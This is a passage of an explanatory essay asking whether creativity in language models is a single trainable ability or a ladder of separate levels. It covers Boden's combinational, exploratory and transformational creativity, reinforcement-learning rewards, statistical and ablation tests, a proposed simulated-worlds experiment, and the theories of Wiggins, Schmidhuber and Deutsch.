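# Is Creativity in Language Models One Trainable Skill or a Ladder of Separate Abilities?

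## What it means to ask whether creativity is one skill

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. People use these models to write stories, suggest research ideas and work on open scientific problems, and some of the output looks inventive. Researchers disagree about whether that inventiveness is one ability or several. Some expect a single ability, so a model that gets better at thinking up product names or word puzzles would also get better at thinking up ideas in physics. Others expect a series of abilities, so a model could master the easier kinds of creative work without getting any closer to the hardest kind.

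Einstein's relativity is the usual test case. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. If a model passed, would that show it could also produce a theory physicists do not have yet?

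If one ability lies behind all new ideas, a model that passes the 1911 test could presumably find the next theory too. But part of what Einstein needed was already in print by 1911. He had published the two postulates of special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, accepts that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but denies that it could come up with those assumptions. If he is right, a model might pass the 1911 test mostly by finishing a derivation that Einstein had begun, and it would not have that help with the next theory, because nobody has written down the opening steps.

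### New, and worth something

Most definitions of creativity have two parts, novelty and value. Margaret Boden, the British cognitive scientist whose scheme much of this literature borrows, defined it in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) as the ability to generate "novel, and valuable, ideas". Her examples of ideas include theories, jokes, houses and jet engines. Almost any random string of letters is new to the world, but, as *Beyond Stochastic Parrots* (Moody, 2025) points out, nobody calls it creative. A polished restatement of a common idea also falls short, because it isn't new.

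"Valuable" is the more contested half of the definition. An ingenious torture device seems creative, which is a problem if value means moral worth. The philosopher Berys Gaut answers that a thing has to be good of its kind, and Moody adopts this view. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird would drop the value condition because they think even failures can be creative. Their example is the logician Gottlob Frege's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, which turned out to be inconsistent. They may be right about Frege, but the condition is hard to give up when the question is about training, because a score that rewards only strangeness would also reward random letters.

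"New" needs a reference point too. In Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell*, a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her comparison is imaginative even though Shakespeare made it first. Boden therefore separates ideas that are new to the person who has them (psychological or P-creativity) from those nobody has had before (historical or H-creativity). Every historically new idea is also new to the person who has it, so research into how people come up with new ideas should study P-creativity.

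If a model derived relativity from texts that predate it, the idea would be new to the model but not to the world. By Boden's reasoning, that doesn't count against the model. Newness to the world also doesn't measure depth, since a limerick nobody has written before can still be shallow.

### How a model gets its abilities

Developers build a language model in two broad phases. In the first, pretraining, they collect an enormous body of text, including much of the web, and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

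$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to real texts. The program writes by sampling a token from the predicted distribution, adding it to the text and repeating.

A model that has only been pretrained does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base is prompted about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar.

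The second phase, post-training, makes the model useful. Developers first train the model to imitate examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) sharply distinguishes two sources of the score. In preference tuning, the score comes from a second model that has learned from human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. With verifiable rewards, it comes from an ordinary program, such as a test suite for computer code or a comparison with a known answer.

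A common algorithm, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows what the reward does. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer's score $r_i$ becomes an "advantage" relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If a model gives eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer therefore gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the rewards don't indicate which answers to make more likely. The model must happen to produce something good before this kind of reinforcement learning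 can make it more frequent.

### Why novelty is hard to score

Writing a program that checks whether an idea is new and good is much harder than writing one that checks a sum. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) consider it nearly impossible to validate that an idea is new to the world, outside a narrow set of cases such as open mathematical conjectures, where a proof can be checked and nobody has one yet. Even in those cases, people must already have posed the question and agreed on what would settle it.

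Newness to the model is easier to measure, since it requires only a record of what the model usually writes. Albalak and colleagues turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measure its distance from a set of reference answers, and multiply that distance by a quality score. Gibberish therefore scores low because its quality is poor, as do clichés because they are close to the reference answers. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) introduces a test based on the same principle. It counts novelty only if the answer suits its context, because a measure of novelty alone does not separate creativity from noise well.

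Somebody still has to supply the quality score. Preference tuning exists because people can often recognise what they want without being able to express it as a formula. Boden notes that even in science, "simplicity" and "elegance" have escaped precise definition. But people may not recognise a good idea when it is really new. Boden recalls Ignaz Semmelweis, whose contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands. A judge model trained on those contemporaries' preferences would presumably have given his idea a low score. So a learned judge is likely to be least reliable on the ideas that depart furthest from accepted thinking.

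Albalak and colleagues add a difficulty specific to training, which they call the creative paradox. Reinforcement makes a rewarded answer more likely to recur, and an answer that recurs is no longer new. A developer would like to reinforce the process that led to the good idea, but the standard update acts on the tokens of the idea itself.

### Three kinds of creativity, and whether they form a ladder

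Boden sorts creative work into three kinds, and physics supplies an example of each.

*Combinational creativity* joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Boden's example is the Bohr–Rutherford model of the atom as a tiny solar system, with electrons in place of planets. The pairing needs an intelligible link that makes it worth keeping, since any computer can, as Boden says, pair ideas at random endlessly.

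*Exploratory creativity* finds new things within the existing rules of a field. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew of a slight shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory of gravity did not account for. They kept Newton's laws and proposed an undiscovered planet near the sun, which they named Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, but proposing it was reasonable because the same approach to Uranus's orbit had already led to the discovery of Neptune.

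*Transformational creativity* changes the rules themselves, so that things become thinkable that were not before. Einstein's treatment of time is the standard case. For an observer moving at speed $v$, the time of an event is

$$t' = \frac{t - vx/c^2}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $x$ is the event's position and $c$ the speed of light. Zahavy recounts that predecessors such as Henri Poincaré called $t'$ a "fictitious time". Einstein took it to be simply time, and with that the single universal time of Newton's physics was gone. The symbols on the page had not changed. General relativity later accounted for Mercury's orbit without any Vulcan.

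These kinds of creativity can be read as rungs on a ladder. Albalak and colleagues present them as a continuum from weaker to stronger, and Hassabis has long talked in a similar way. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, trace their interest in the subject to a 2023 talk in which he set out three tiers of AI creativity: interpolation, extrapolation and invention. His favourite illustration is move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sae Dol in 2016 and which commentators first took for a mistake. Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, class the move as exploratory because AlphaGo was playing within the rules of Go. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, describes it as a glimpse and says that "true original invention will require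 something more", such as inventing a game as deep as Go.

Boden's own account is less of a ladder than this suggests. Writing in 2009, she thought combination was the easiest kind of creativity for people but the hardest for computers, which lacked a person's store of knowledge. In her view, most of what celebrated scientists do is exploration, including most of Crick and Watson's work. The border between exploration and transformation is also blurry, because even a trivial change to a rule permits something that was impossible before, and somebody has to judge whether the change is fundamental.

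She also mentions the objection that transformation is just exploration one level up, a search through possible rules rather than within them. She replies that only transformation changes the starting rules. That is a fair way to distinguish the two activities, but it does not settle whether they require different abilities.

### The two views

A level is one step on a proposed ladder of creative abilities, such as combining known ideas or replacing the rules of a field.

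On the single-skill view, one underlying ability produces novel ideas at every level of creative work, so training it on some tasks improves performance on the rest.

*The ladder view:* higher levels of creative work need further abilities, which training on lower levels does not supply.

The question of whether creativity divides by subject is easy to confuse with the question of whether it divides into levels. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) ask whether a language model's creative performance reflects one general capacity or a set of abilities tied to domains such as humour, storytelling and science. Psychologists have long argued over the same question about people, since someone who writes good poetry need not be inventive at engineering. If skill at jokes had nothing to do with skill at hypotheses, that would count against the single-skill view. It would matter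 much less to the ladder view, because a model could be equally good at combining ideas in every subject and still never change the rules of any of them.

The single-skill view could also be true simply because the one ability behind new ideas is mostly general competence. Quality is half of creativity, and it depends on reasoning, command of language and the ability to follow instructions. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) argues that removing all effects of general capability would therefore remove part of creativity too. Boden similarly holds that creativity is an aspect of ordinary intelligence, not a special faculty.

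### One ability, or one trainable ability?

The single-skill view makes a claim about structure, that one ability lies behind creative work at all levels, and a claim about training, that reward can increase that ability. People often argue for one and conclude the other, but either could be true without the other. Height helps in basketball, volleyball and the high jump, so people who are good at one will tend to be good at the others, but practicing them doesn't make an adult taller. Creativity in language models could likewise be a single ability whose level is fixed by pretraining. It could also consist of several abilities, each of which improves with the right kind of practice.

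| | Reward can train it | Reward cannot train it |
|---|---|---|
| **One ability** | Rewarding novelty on tasks that are easy to score improves creative work at every level. | Creative work at all levels improves together when the underlying model improves; rewarding novelty adds little beyond the practice tasks. |
| **Several abilities, in levels** | Reward helps at the level where developers apply it; inventing theories needs practice tasks of its own. | Reward helps at the lower levels at most; inventing theories needs something else, such as a different design or different data. |

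The single-skill view is the top left cell. The ladder view covers the whole bottom row, because it concerns what models gain from training on lower levels and leaves open what training on the highest level might do. Zahavy's view belongs at the bottom right, at least for models that learn from text, because he thinks the missing ability needs simulations of the physical world to ground abstract symbols. Hassabis's "something more" would fit either bottom cell.

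Albalak and colleagues are harder to place. They suspect that creativity "cannot be learned through conventional means", which seems to put them in the right-hand column, but their remedy uses reinforcement learning. They reward one model for writing short guidance that helps a second, unchanged model to answer creatively. So whether reward can train creativity may depend on what is rewarded, and a failure with one method is only limited evidence about the others.

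The question matters in practice because training problems are scarce for some kinds of creative work. Developers can produce thousands of mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, but they cannot do the same for new theories of physics. There are only a few historical examples, and ordinary training text already contains them. Much of the evidence supporting general relativity also arrived after Einstein had finished the theory, so a reward based on that evidence would have been long delayed.

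In the top left cell of the table, the shortage hardly matters because practice on problems that are easy to produce carries over. In the bottom left cell, it is the main obstacle, and effort should go into building tasks that require a change of rules. Franceschelli and Musolesi doubt that anyone knows how to do this systematically. They call testing for transformational creativity an open and potentially unsolvable problem, partly because designing such a task already takes transformational creativity. In the bottom right cell, better tasks would not help.

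The two views lead to different forecasts from the same scores. If a model improves steadily on creative puzzles, someone who holds the single-skill view should raise their estimate that it will one day produce a new physical theory, whereas someone who holds the ladder view should expect better puzzle answers.

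## What evidence would tell the two views apart

Suppose a language model does well at combining known ideas, moderately well at exploring the rules of a field and very poorly at changing them. These scores fit a ladder of separate abilities, but they also fit a single ability if each task is harder than the last. In the same way, a high jumper may use one ability at every height, yet always clear 1.6 metres, clear 1.8 half the time and almost never clear 2.0.

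Sorting abilities into layers on theoretical grounds doesn't tell the two views apart either. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) arrange 14 abilities in three layers, with perception and memory at the bottom and creativity at the top. They base the layers on the order in which people develop the abilities and on which abilities seem to build on others. They treat these dependencies as hypotheses that still need causal tests.

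### Two models, one set of scores

Let $t$ stand for a model's creative ability and $b$ for the difficulty of a task. A logistic formula of the kind that test designers use for exam questions gives the chance of success:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(t-b)}}$$

A model succeeds half the time on tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. If combination has a difficulty of −1, exploration 1 and transformation 4, a model with ability $t = 1$ succeeds on 88% of combination tasks, 50% of exploration tasks and 4.7% of transformation tasks.

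Now build a ladder. The two lower levels work as before, but transformation requires success at the exploration level and also a separate ability $s$, which works 9.5% of the time:

$$p_{\text{top}} = p_{\text{middle}} \times s = 0.50 \times 0.095 \approx 0.047$$

The two models' top scores differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. They become clearly different only when something changes. For example, training on the two lower levels might raise $t$ from 1 to 3 and leave $s$ unchanged.

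| Level | Both models before training | Single-skill model after | Ladder model after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Exploration | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| Transformation | 4.7% | 27% | 8.4% |

The ladder model's top score also rises, nearly doubling, because transformation in that model still draws on the exploratory ability. A rise at the top is therefore not enough to refute the ladder view, and the size of the rise is what matters. In the ladder model, the top score can never pass 9.5%, however much the lower-level abilities improve, while in the single-skill model it reaches 50% at $t = 4$.

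Both models are caricatures, and the value 0.095 has no source except the need to match the scores.

### Sudden jumps

A new ability can seem to appear all at once when the skills behind it have only improved, so a sudden jump doesn't by itself show that a model has climbed to a new rung. Suppose a new theory takes four steps: noticing an anomaly, dropping an assumption, writing a replacement and deriving a prediction from it. If each step succeeds half the time, all four succeed $0.5^4$, or about 6%, of the time. At 90% per step, the figure is $0.9^4$, or about 66%. Someone who saw only finished theories would see the jump but not the improvement in each step that caused it.

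*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a related argument by Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) that some jumps disappear when researchers replace an all-or-nothing score, such as an exact match, with a smoother one, such as the probability the model gives to the correct tokens.

The four-step calculation assumes that steps fail independently, but often they don't. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested models on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single tasks. If failures were independent, it would have passed about 35% of the longest chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because the grading did not recheck every intermediate step, but a model that completes the early part of a chain also tends to complete the rest. The calculation is therefore useful as a baseline for comparison, but it predicts actual results poorly.

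Some jumps do mark a new component. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied copies of small models saved at many points in training. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at different times in different runs, along with new attention patterns (the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction). When the patterns from just after the jump were copied into the model saved just before it, the earlier model gained most of the ability. A jump in creative work would support the ladder view only if there were similar evidence of a new component, and evidence that lower-level training does not produce it.

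### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

| Test | Single-skill prediction | Ladder prediction | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across models | Scores at all levels rise together | Usually the same, because the top level also draws on lower ones | General capability; weak scoring |
| Training on one level, testing on another | The top score rises as far as the lower-level gains imply | The top score rises a little and meets a ceiling | Missing knowledge; general improvement; scores near zero |
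| Removing one ability | Damage that hurts the top level also hurts the lower ones | The top level can fail while the lower ones survive | General damage; parts that many tasks share |
| Prospective discovery | Better lower-level work brings discoveries that change the rules | It brings more discoveries within the rules | Human help; rarity; disputes over what changes a rule |

### Correlation across models

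The easiest test is to score many existing language models at every level and check whether the scores rise together. For five language models with $t$ = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation between exploration and transformation scores is 0.86 in the single-skill model. In the ladder model, the correlation is exactly 1 if $s$ is 0.095 for all five, because every transformation score is the same fraction of the exploration score. The ladder model gives the higher correlation even though it has two abilities, because correlations reflect only abilities on which the language models differ. The test therefore can't detect an ability that all current language models lack to the same degree.

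General capability is the main confound. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 language models on ten standard benchmarks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that such factors are often proxies for model size, and finds that the dominant factor disappears in a statistical model that separates size from capability. A single number can also predict most scores but miss differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses one capability number per model with good results, but cites an analysis that found a second dimension, which describes models with strong coding but poor vision and mathematics, a profile common in Claude models.

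Psychologists have met this problem in human intelligence, where scores on different tests also rise together. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, describe a model in which separate abilities help each other grow:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

Here $t$ is time, $x_i$ is one ability, $a_i$ is its growth rate and $K_i$ is its own limit. $M_{ij}$ is how strongly ability $j$ boosts the growth of ability $i$. The limits are unrelated, so the abilities have no common source, but they become correlated as they grow. If every ability boosts every other equally, the model implies exactly the same pattern of correlations as a single general factor. *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects* (2020) reaches a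 similar result for two abilities that affect each other over time, if researchers measure them only once.

Scoring can make the correlation between levels look too low or too high. *CreativityPrism* (2025) points out that some novelty measures compare an answer with human writing, and others with known solutions or common associations, so a low correlation may only mean that the measures differ. Using the same judge for every level can create a correlation. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model's creativity ratings tracked elaboration most closely and showed no correlation with surprise or usefulness. If that judge scored every level, a model that elaborated more would look more creative at all of them.

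### Training on one level and testing on another

Training is an intervention, so it can reveal what correlations hide. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, work out what must happen if one hidden ability $\eta$ causes every score. Let $X_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is how strongly score $i$ depends on the ability and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. A randomised treatment that acts only through $\eta$ must then satisfy

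$$\frac{\text{effect on } X_i}{\lambda_i} = \frac{\text{effect on } X_j}{\lambda_j}$$

If the treatment moves one score and leaves another alone, the one-ability account is false, however well it fits the correlations.

That formula assumes straight-line relationships, which percentages do not have. In the worked example, the equality holds for log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Training shifts the log-odds by 2 at every level in the single-skill model, but by only 0.6 at the top level in the ladder model.

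Even a real change is hard to detect when scores are near zero. If transformation had a difficulty of 8 instead of 4, the same training would raise the single-skill model's top score from 0.09% to 0.67%. A test with 100 problems would then have a roughly even chance of recording no successes after training. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, a study of how people infer others' thoughts and feelings, makes the general point that finding an effect on one task but little effect on another is neither necessary nor sufficient to show two abilities.

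Titz (2025), in *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement*, recommends a test that makes weaker assumptions. It involves plotting each group's exploration score against its transformation score. If one ability drives both scores, and more of it never lowers either, the points lie on a curve that never falls. Titz compares this to travel. At a steady speed, distance and time rise together, but a traffic jam can make a shorter trip take more time than a longer one, and then one dimension can't account for both distance and time.

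Suppose models trained on exploration score 88% on exploration problems and 8% on transformation problems, while models trained on transformation score 60% and 30%. Each group beats the other on the kind of problem it was trained on, so no single curve along which both scores rise can fit the two groups. The test problems need to be unfamiliar, because practice with a particular format could produce the same pattern.

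A failure to transfer may also come from missing knowledge. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic stories so that they could control what was in each model's training data. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer reasoning to a new kind of story when that kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the relevant pretraining data, but succeeded at 1%. Someone who saw only the failures might have concluded that the models lacked an ability.

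The training must also raise $t$. If a model improves only on the puzzles it practised, $t$ has not risen, and an unchanged score at the top level is not evidence for or against a ladder. A higher average may also mean that a model solves the same tasks more reliably. Among the 19 models that Wan and colleagues tested, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts varied by only seven percentage points, while the share solved all five times varied by 44.

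### Removing one ability

Transfer alone would not settle the question, because lower-level training might improve two separate abilities at once. Researchers could test for this by disabling one ability and checking whether the other still works.

The two views differ on whether damage can hurt transformation without hurting exploration. In the ladder model, setting $s$ to zero eliminates transformation but leaves exploration at 50%, whereas in the single-skill model, anything that lowers $t$ lowers every score. Damaging the exploratory ability would not tell the views apart, because both expect that to hurt transformation.

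Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ran removal tests on six models, using 46 tasks in language and in formal, social and physical reasoning. For each task, they found the 0.1% of neurons (small computing units) that mattered most and replaced their activity with activity from a slightly altered problem that had a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. So separable parts can form in models without anyone designing them. The domains did not include creativity, and testing transformation this way would require a model that already succeeds at it fairly often, since a score near zero has little room to fall.

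Removing a part can also make it seem specialised when it isn't. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes an experiment on a simulated chip that ran old video games. Disabling certain individual transistors stopped one game but not the others, as if the chip contained a "Donkey Kong transistor". Those transistors actually performed simple operations such as addition. A neuron that matters only for transformation tasks might likewise perform a simple operation that those tasks happen to need.

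Damage may also be too broad. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) uses random removals as a control and recommends two more controls: varying the amount removed, and comparing different removals that do equal harm to general language performance.

### Prospective discovery

Models can do well on a supposed test of discovery by remembering the answer, so *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that rediscovering a known result does not establish scientific creativity. It considers the evidence stronger when a system is limited to knowledge from before a certain date, and strongest when the problem is still open. Researchers should record the question, the available information, the system's set-up and the human contributions before anyone knows the result.

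Date limits are hard to enforce. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) can fully control which documents a system looks up, but treats knowledge already in the model as a remaining threat. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) reports the same problem with its blind tests, which keep the source conclusions out of the workspace but cannot rule out that the model was pretrained on the papers.

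An open problem removes most of that worry, so prospective discovery is the best evidence that a model has reached the top level. It is weaker evidence about how the model got there, because a new theory from a model with every kind of training would fit both views. To tell the views apart, researchers would have to give the same open problems to models with and without lower-level training, and someone would have to judge which discoveries changed the rules.

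Failure is also hard to interpret, because a model with a 1% chance of solving each of 100 open problems would solve none of them about 37% of the time.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would be easiest to run in invented worlds, each with a few made-up laws and a simulator that computes what happens. At the combination level, the model must combine two laws to build a working device. At the exploration level, an object strays from its predicted path, and the model must find the hidden body causing the deviation, as astronomers did when they found Neptune. At the transformation level, no hidden body explains the deviation, as with Mercury's orbit, so the model must replace one of the laws, using a quantity that appears in no law in its training text.

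The simulator tests whether the device works or whether the proposal predicts new observations, so no judge has to decide whether the idea is good. A search of the training text shows whether the answer is new to the model.

Researchers would pretrain one model from scratch, with separate data for each phase as in Zhang and colleagues, and set the difficulty so that it starts near 50% on exploration and 5% on transformation. Copies of it would go into five groups. The four that train further would get equal numbers of problems and updates, and every group would include several runs:

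- no further training
- routine calculation with the given laws, with no reward for novelty
- combination and exploration, with a reward for new answers that work
- transformation, with the same reward
- combination and exploration for half the training, then transformation

The routine group shows how much training of any kind helps. The transformation group shows whether the model can learn the top level, and provides the second point for Titz's plot. The last group follows a suggestion by Fang and colleagues to compare direct training with training in stages.

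The transformation group's starting score matters because the model needs some correct answers to reinforce. If every problem has a 4.7% success rate and the model writes eight answers to each, about a third of the problems will yield a correct answer, but none will if the success rate is zero. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) solves this by mixing in easier problems. Here, those should also be transformation problems, or the group would become the same as the staged group.

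All groups then practise the answer format on trivial examples before attempting new problems at every level, in worlds that none of them trained in. Researchers also give each model some replacement laws and ask it to calculate with them. If a model cannot do this, it lacks the mathematics, and its failures at transformation are weak evidence about its creativity.

The test should measure success with one attempt per problem and with 128. A model that averages 4.7% on single attempts could have a small chance of solving every problem, or it could always solve a few and never the rest. With 128 attempts, it would solve nearly every problem in the first case but still only 4.7% in the second. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses larger sampling budgets in this way and audits the solutions for invalid shortcuts. Four hundred transformation problems from 100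 worlds would be better than 400 from ten, because a model that solves one problem from a world tends to solve the others too. Wan and colleagues had only eleven worlds for their longest chains, and all their models' confidence intervals overlapped.

The single-skill view would be less plausible if a group trained on the lower levels scored about 88% on new exploration problems and could calculate with replacement laws, but still scored no more than 9.5% on transformation. The evidence would be stronger if the transformation group scored higher on transformation and lower on exploration. Researchers could then disable whatever that group had gained and test whether it could still solve exploration problems.

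If the lower-levels group scored around 27% on transformation without training on it, that would count against the ladder view. If the routine group did equally well, the results would still count against the ladder view, but the single ability would look like general competence, and rewarding novelty would have added nothing. If the lower-levels group scored about 15%, the result would fit neither numerical model and would suggest that lower-level training supplies part of what the top level needs.

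If the transformation group doesn't improve at transformation either, the experiment can't tell the two views apart, because the problems may have been too hard for a model of the size used. Zhang and colleagues' models had only 100 million parameters.

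## Theoretical arguments for one skill and for a ladder

Boden mentions the objection that transformation is just exploration one level up. If that is right, there is less reason to expect a separate ability at the top of the ladder. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins (2006) formalized this objection in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* by rewriting exploration and transformation as two searches with the same form.

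### Changing the rules as a second search

Wiggins imagines a universe $U$ of every possible idea, half-finished ones included. Three sets of rules then describe a creative person or program:

- $R$ determines which ideas belong to the field, such as which pieces of music count as Bach chorales.
- $T$ is the creator's technique, which turns the ideas found so far into the next ones to consider.
- $E$ determines how good an idea is.

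An expert organist and a beginner who harmonise the same tune in Bach's style share $R$ but differ in $T$. A given $T$ may also never reach some of the ideas that $R$ permits, so a creator who has run out of ideas may only need a better technique.

Exploration consists of applying $T$ again and again and keeping the results that $E$ favours. To describe transformation, Wiggins notes that the rules are themselves expressions in some language, so a second search can run over whatever that language can express:

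$$\langle U, R, T, E \rangle \;\longrightarrow\; \langle L, R_L, T_L, E_L \rangle$$

The set $L$ contains all expressible rules. $R_L$ determines which are well-formed, $T_L$ turns existing rules into new ones, and $E_L$ evaluates the result. The full version also includes the interpreters that turn written rules into behaviour. At a minimum, a change of rules is worth making if it allows a new idea that scores well under $E$.

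The chemist August Kekulé's work on benzene fits this description. Chemists had pictured carbon atoms joining into chains, and he changed $R$ to allow rings as well. He could keep the same $E$, because the test was still whether a structure explained the chemical data. Wiggins adds that changing the rules isn't always the greater achievement, because the change may admit only one dull idea, while a hard search within fixed rules may find something important.

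Wiggins concedes that a search over rules, unlike a search within them, requires the creator to be aware in some sense of its own rules, since otherwise it could change them only by accident. A language model can easily meet this requirement in much of physics. For example, textbooks state Newton's laws, and a model can write altered versions in the same notation. The requirement is harder to meet for habits of thought that nobody has written down. Luke and Cronin, in *Transformation Is All You Need*, think benzene was such a case. In their view, rings broke no rule but were so unusual that Kekulé was unlikely to think of them.

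Luke and Cronin also model transformation as a higher-level search, but they expect it to be much slower and to need a different measure of success. A composer can judge a melody by listening, but has to write pieces in a new system of harmony and see how they turn out before judging the system. If a fair trial of one system takes 1,000 pieces, comparing 1,000 systems takes a million pieces. They suggest scoring each way of organising a problem by the best or average value of the ideas it has produced so far, and leave open whether novelty should count too.

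In *A closer look at creativity as search*, Ritchie points out that the original framework never defined how the higher search arrives at a particular new system. In his repaired version, a new system is a transformation of the old one if the higher search can reach it from the old one and the two differ in which ideas belong to the field. He acknowledges that a difference of one idea would be enough. He suggests guiding the search with measures of each system's behaviour, such as the share of its untypical products that are good.

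According to these replies, the higher search is slower and harder to score, but the only extra ability they identify is awareness of the rules. The formal argument doesn't establish a single skill either, because two searches can have the same form and draw on different skills. Choosing a chess move and inventing a recipe both involve rules, technique and evaluation, yet practising one does little for the other. In Wiggins's notation, $T$ and $T_L$ are separate, so training could improve $T$ without changing $T_L$, which is what the ladder view predicts.

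Luke and Cronin think transformation happens constantly in everyday life, as when a coach tells a golfer to hold the club like a bird, or a teacher presents negotiation as problem solving. If these small changes exercise the same ability as large ones, developers have far more training material than a handful of scientific revolutions. But that is far from certain, since a new way to grip a golf club may have little in common with a new theory of gravity.

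### Creativity as compression

Wiggins deliberately left open what makes an idea good. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008) gives one answer in *Driven by Compression Progress*. He argues that ideas in science, art and jokes are interesting to the extent that they help a learner describe its past observations more briefly.

His learner stores its whole history of observations, $h$, and keeps looking for a shorter program that reproduces it. Let $C(p,h)$ be the length in bits of such a program $p$. When learning replaces an old program with a new one, the reward is the number of bits saved:

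$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

Both programs must reproduce the same history. If the old one took 10,000 bits and the new one takes 9,200, the reward is 800. If the learner finds no shorter program the next day, the reward is 0.

A learner rewarded for improving its compression of what it observes gets no reward for sitting in the dark, where it can already predict everything, or for watching random noise, which no program can compress. Schmidhuber's first systems, in 1990, rewarded prediction errors instead, which could have kept a learner watching noise forever. Rewarding improvement also addresses part of what Albalak and colleagues call the creative paradox, because repeating a discovery saves no more bits and so brings no more reward.

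Schmidhuber applies the same formula to every level of creative work. A joke connects familiar things so that describing them together takes fewer bits than describing them separately. Newton's law of gravity shortens the description of every falling apple, and Schmidhuber counts general relativity as further progress because it compactly explains deviations from Newton's predictions. He reserves the word "discovery" for unusually large reductions. On this account, Einstein and a comedian differ in how much they reduce the number of bits needed, and no level of creative work requires a new ability.

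But a single reward can depend on several skills, just as a decathlon's total score depends on ten events. Schmidhuber says his framework specifies the objective of a creative system and leaves open how the system achieves it.

One of his own examples shows why this matters. The digits of π look random, and a learner that only counts how often digits follow one another will never predict them better than chance. A learner that searches over programs could find the short program that computes them all and receive a large reward, while the first learner would receive none however long it trained. Both have the same objective, but only the second can represent the regularity. A defender of the ladder view could make the same argument about a model that finds patterns within physics but cannot represent a new kind of physical law.

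Pretraining already teaches language models to compress their training text, because a model that assigns high probabilities to the text that comes next can encode that text in few bits. On Schmidhuber's account, this kind of learning still lacks the choice of what to observe next, which a scientist makes when picking experiments. Rewarding that choice would be difficult, because the compressor may need a long time to find a shorter encoding, and the learner must then work out which earlier action led to it.

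### Explanation as all or nothing

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in treating theories as bold conjectures, which evidence can test but does not supply. On this view, theories do not come from compressing observations. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him describing science as seeing a problem, guessing at explanations, and then criticising and testing them.

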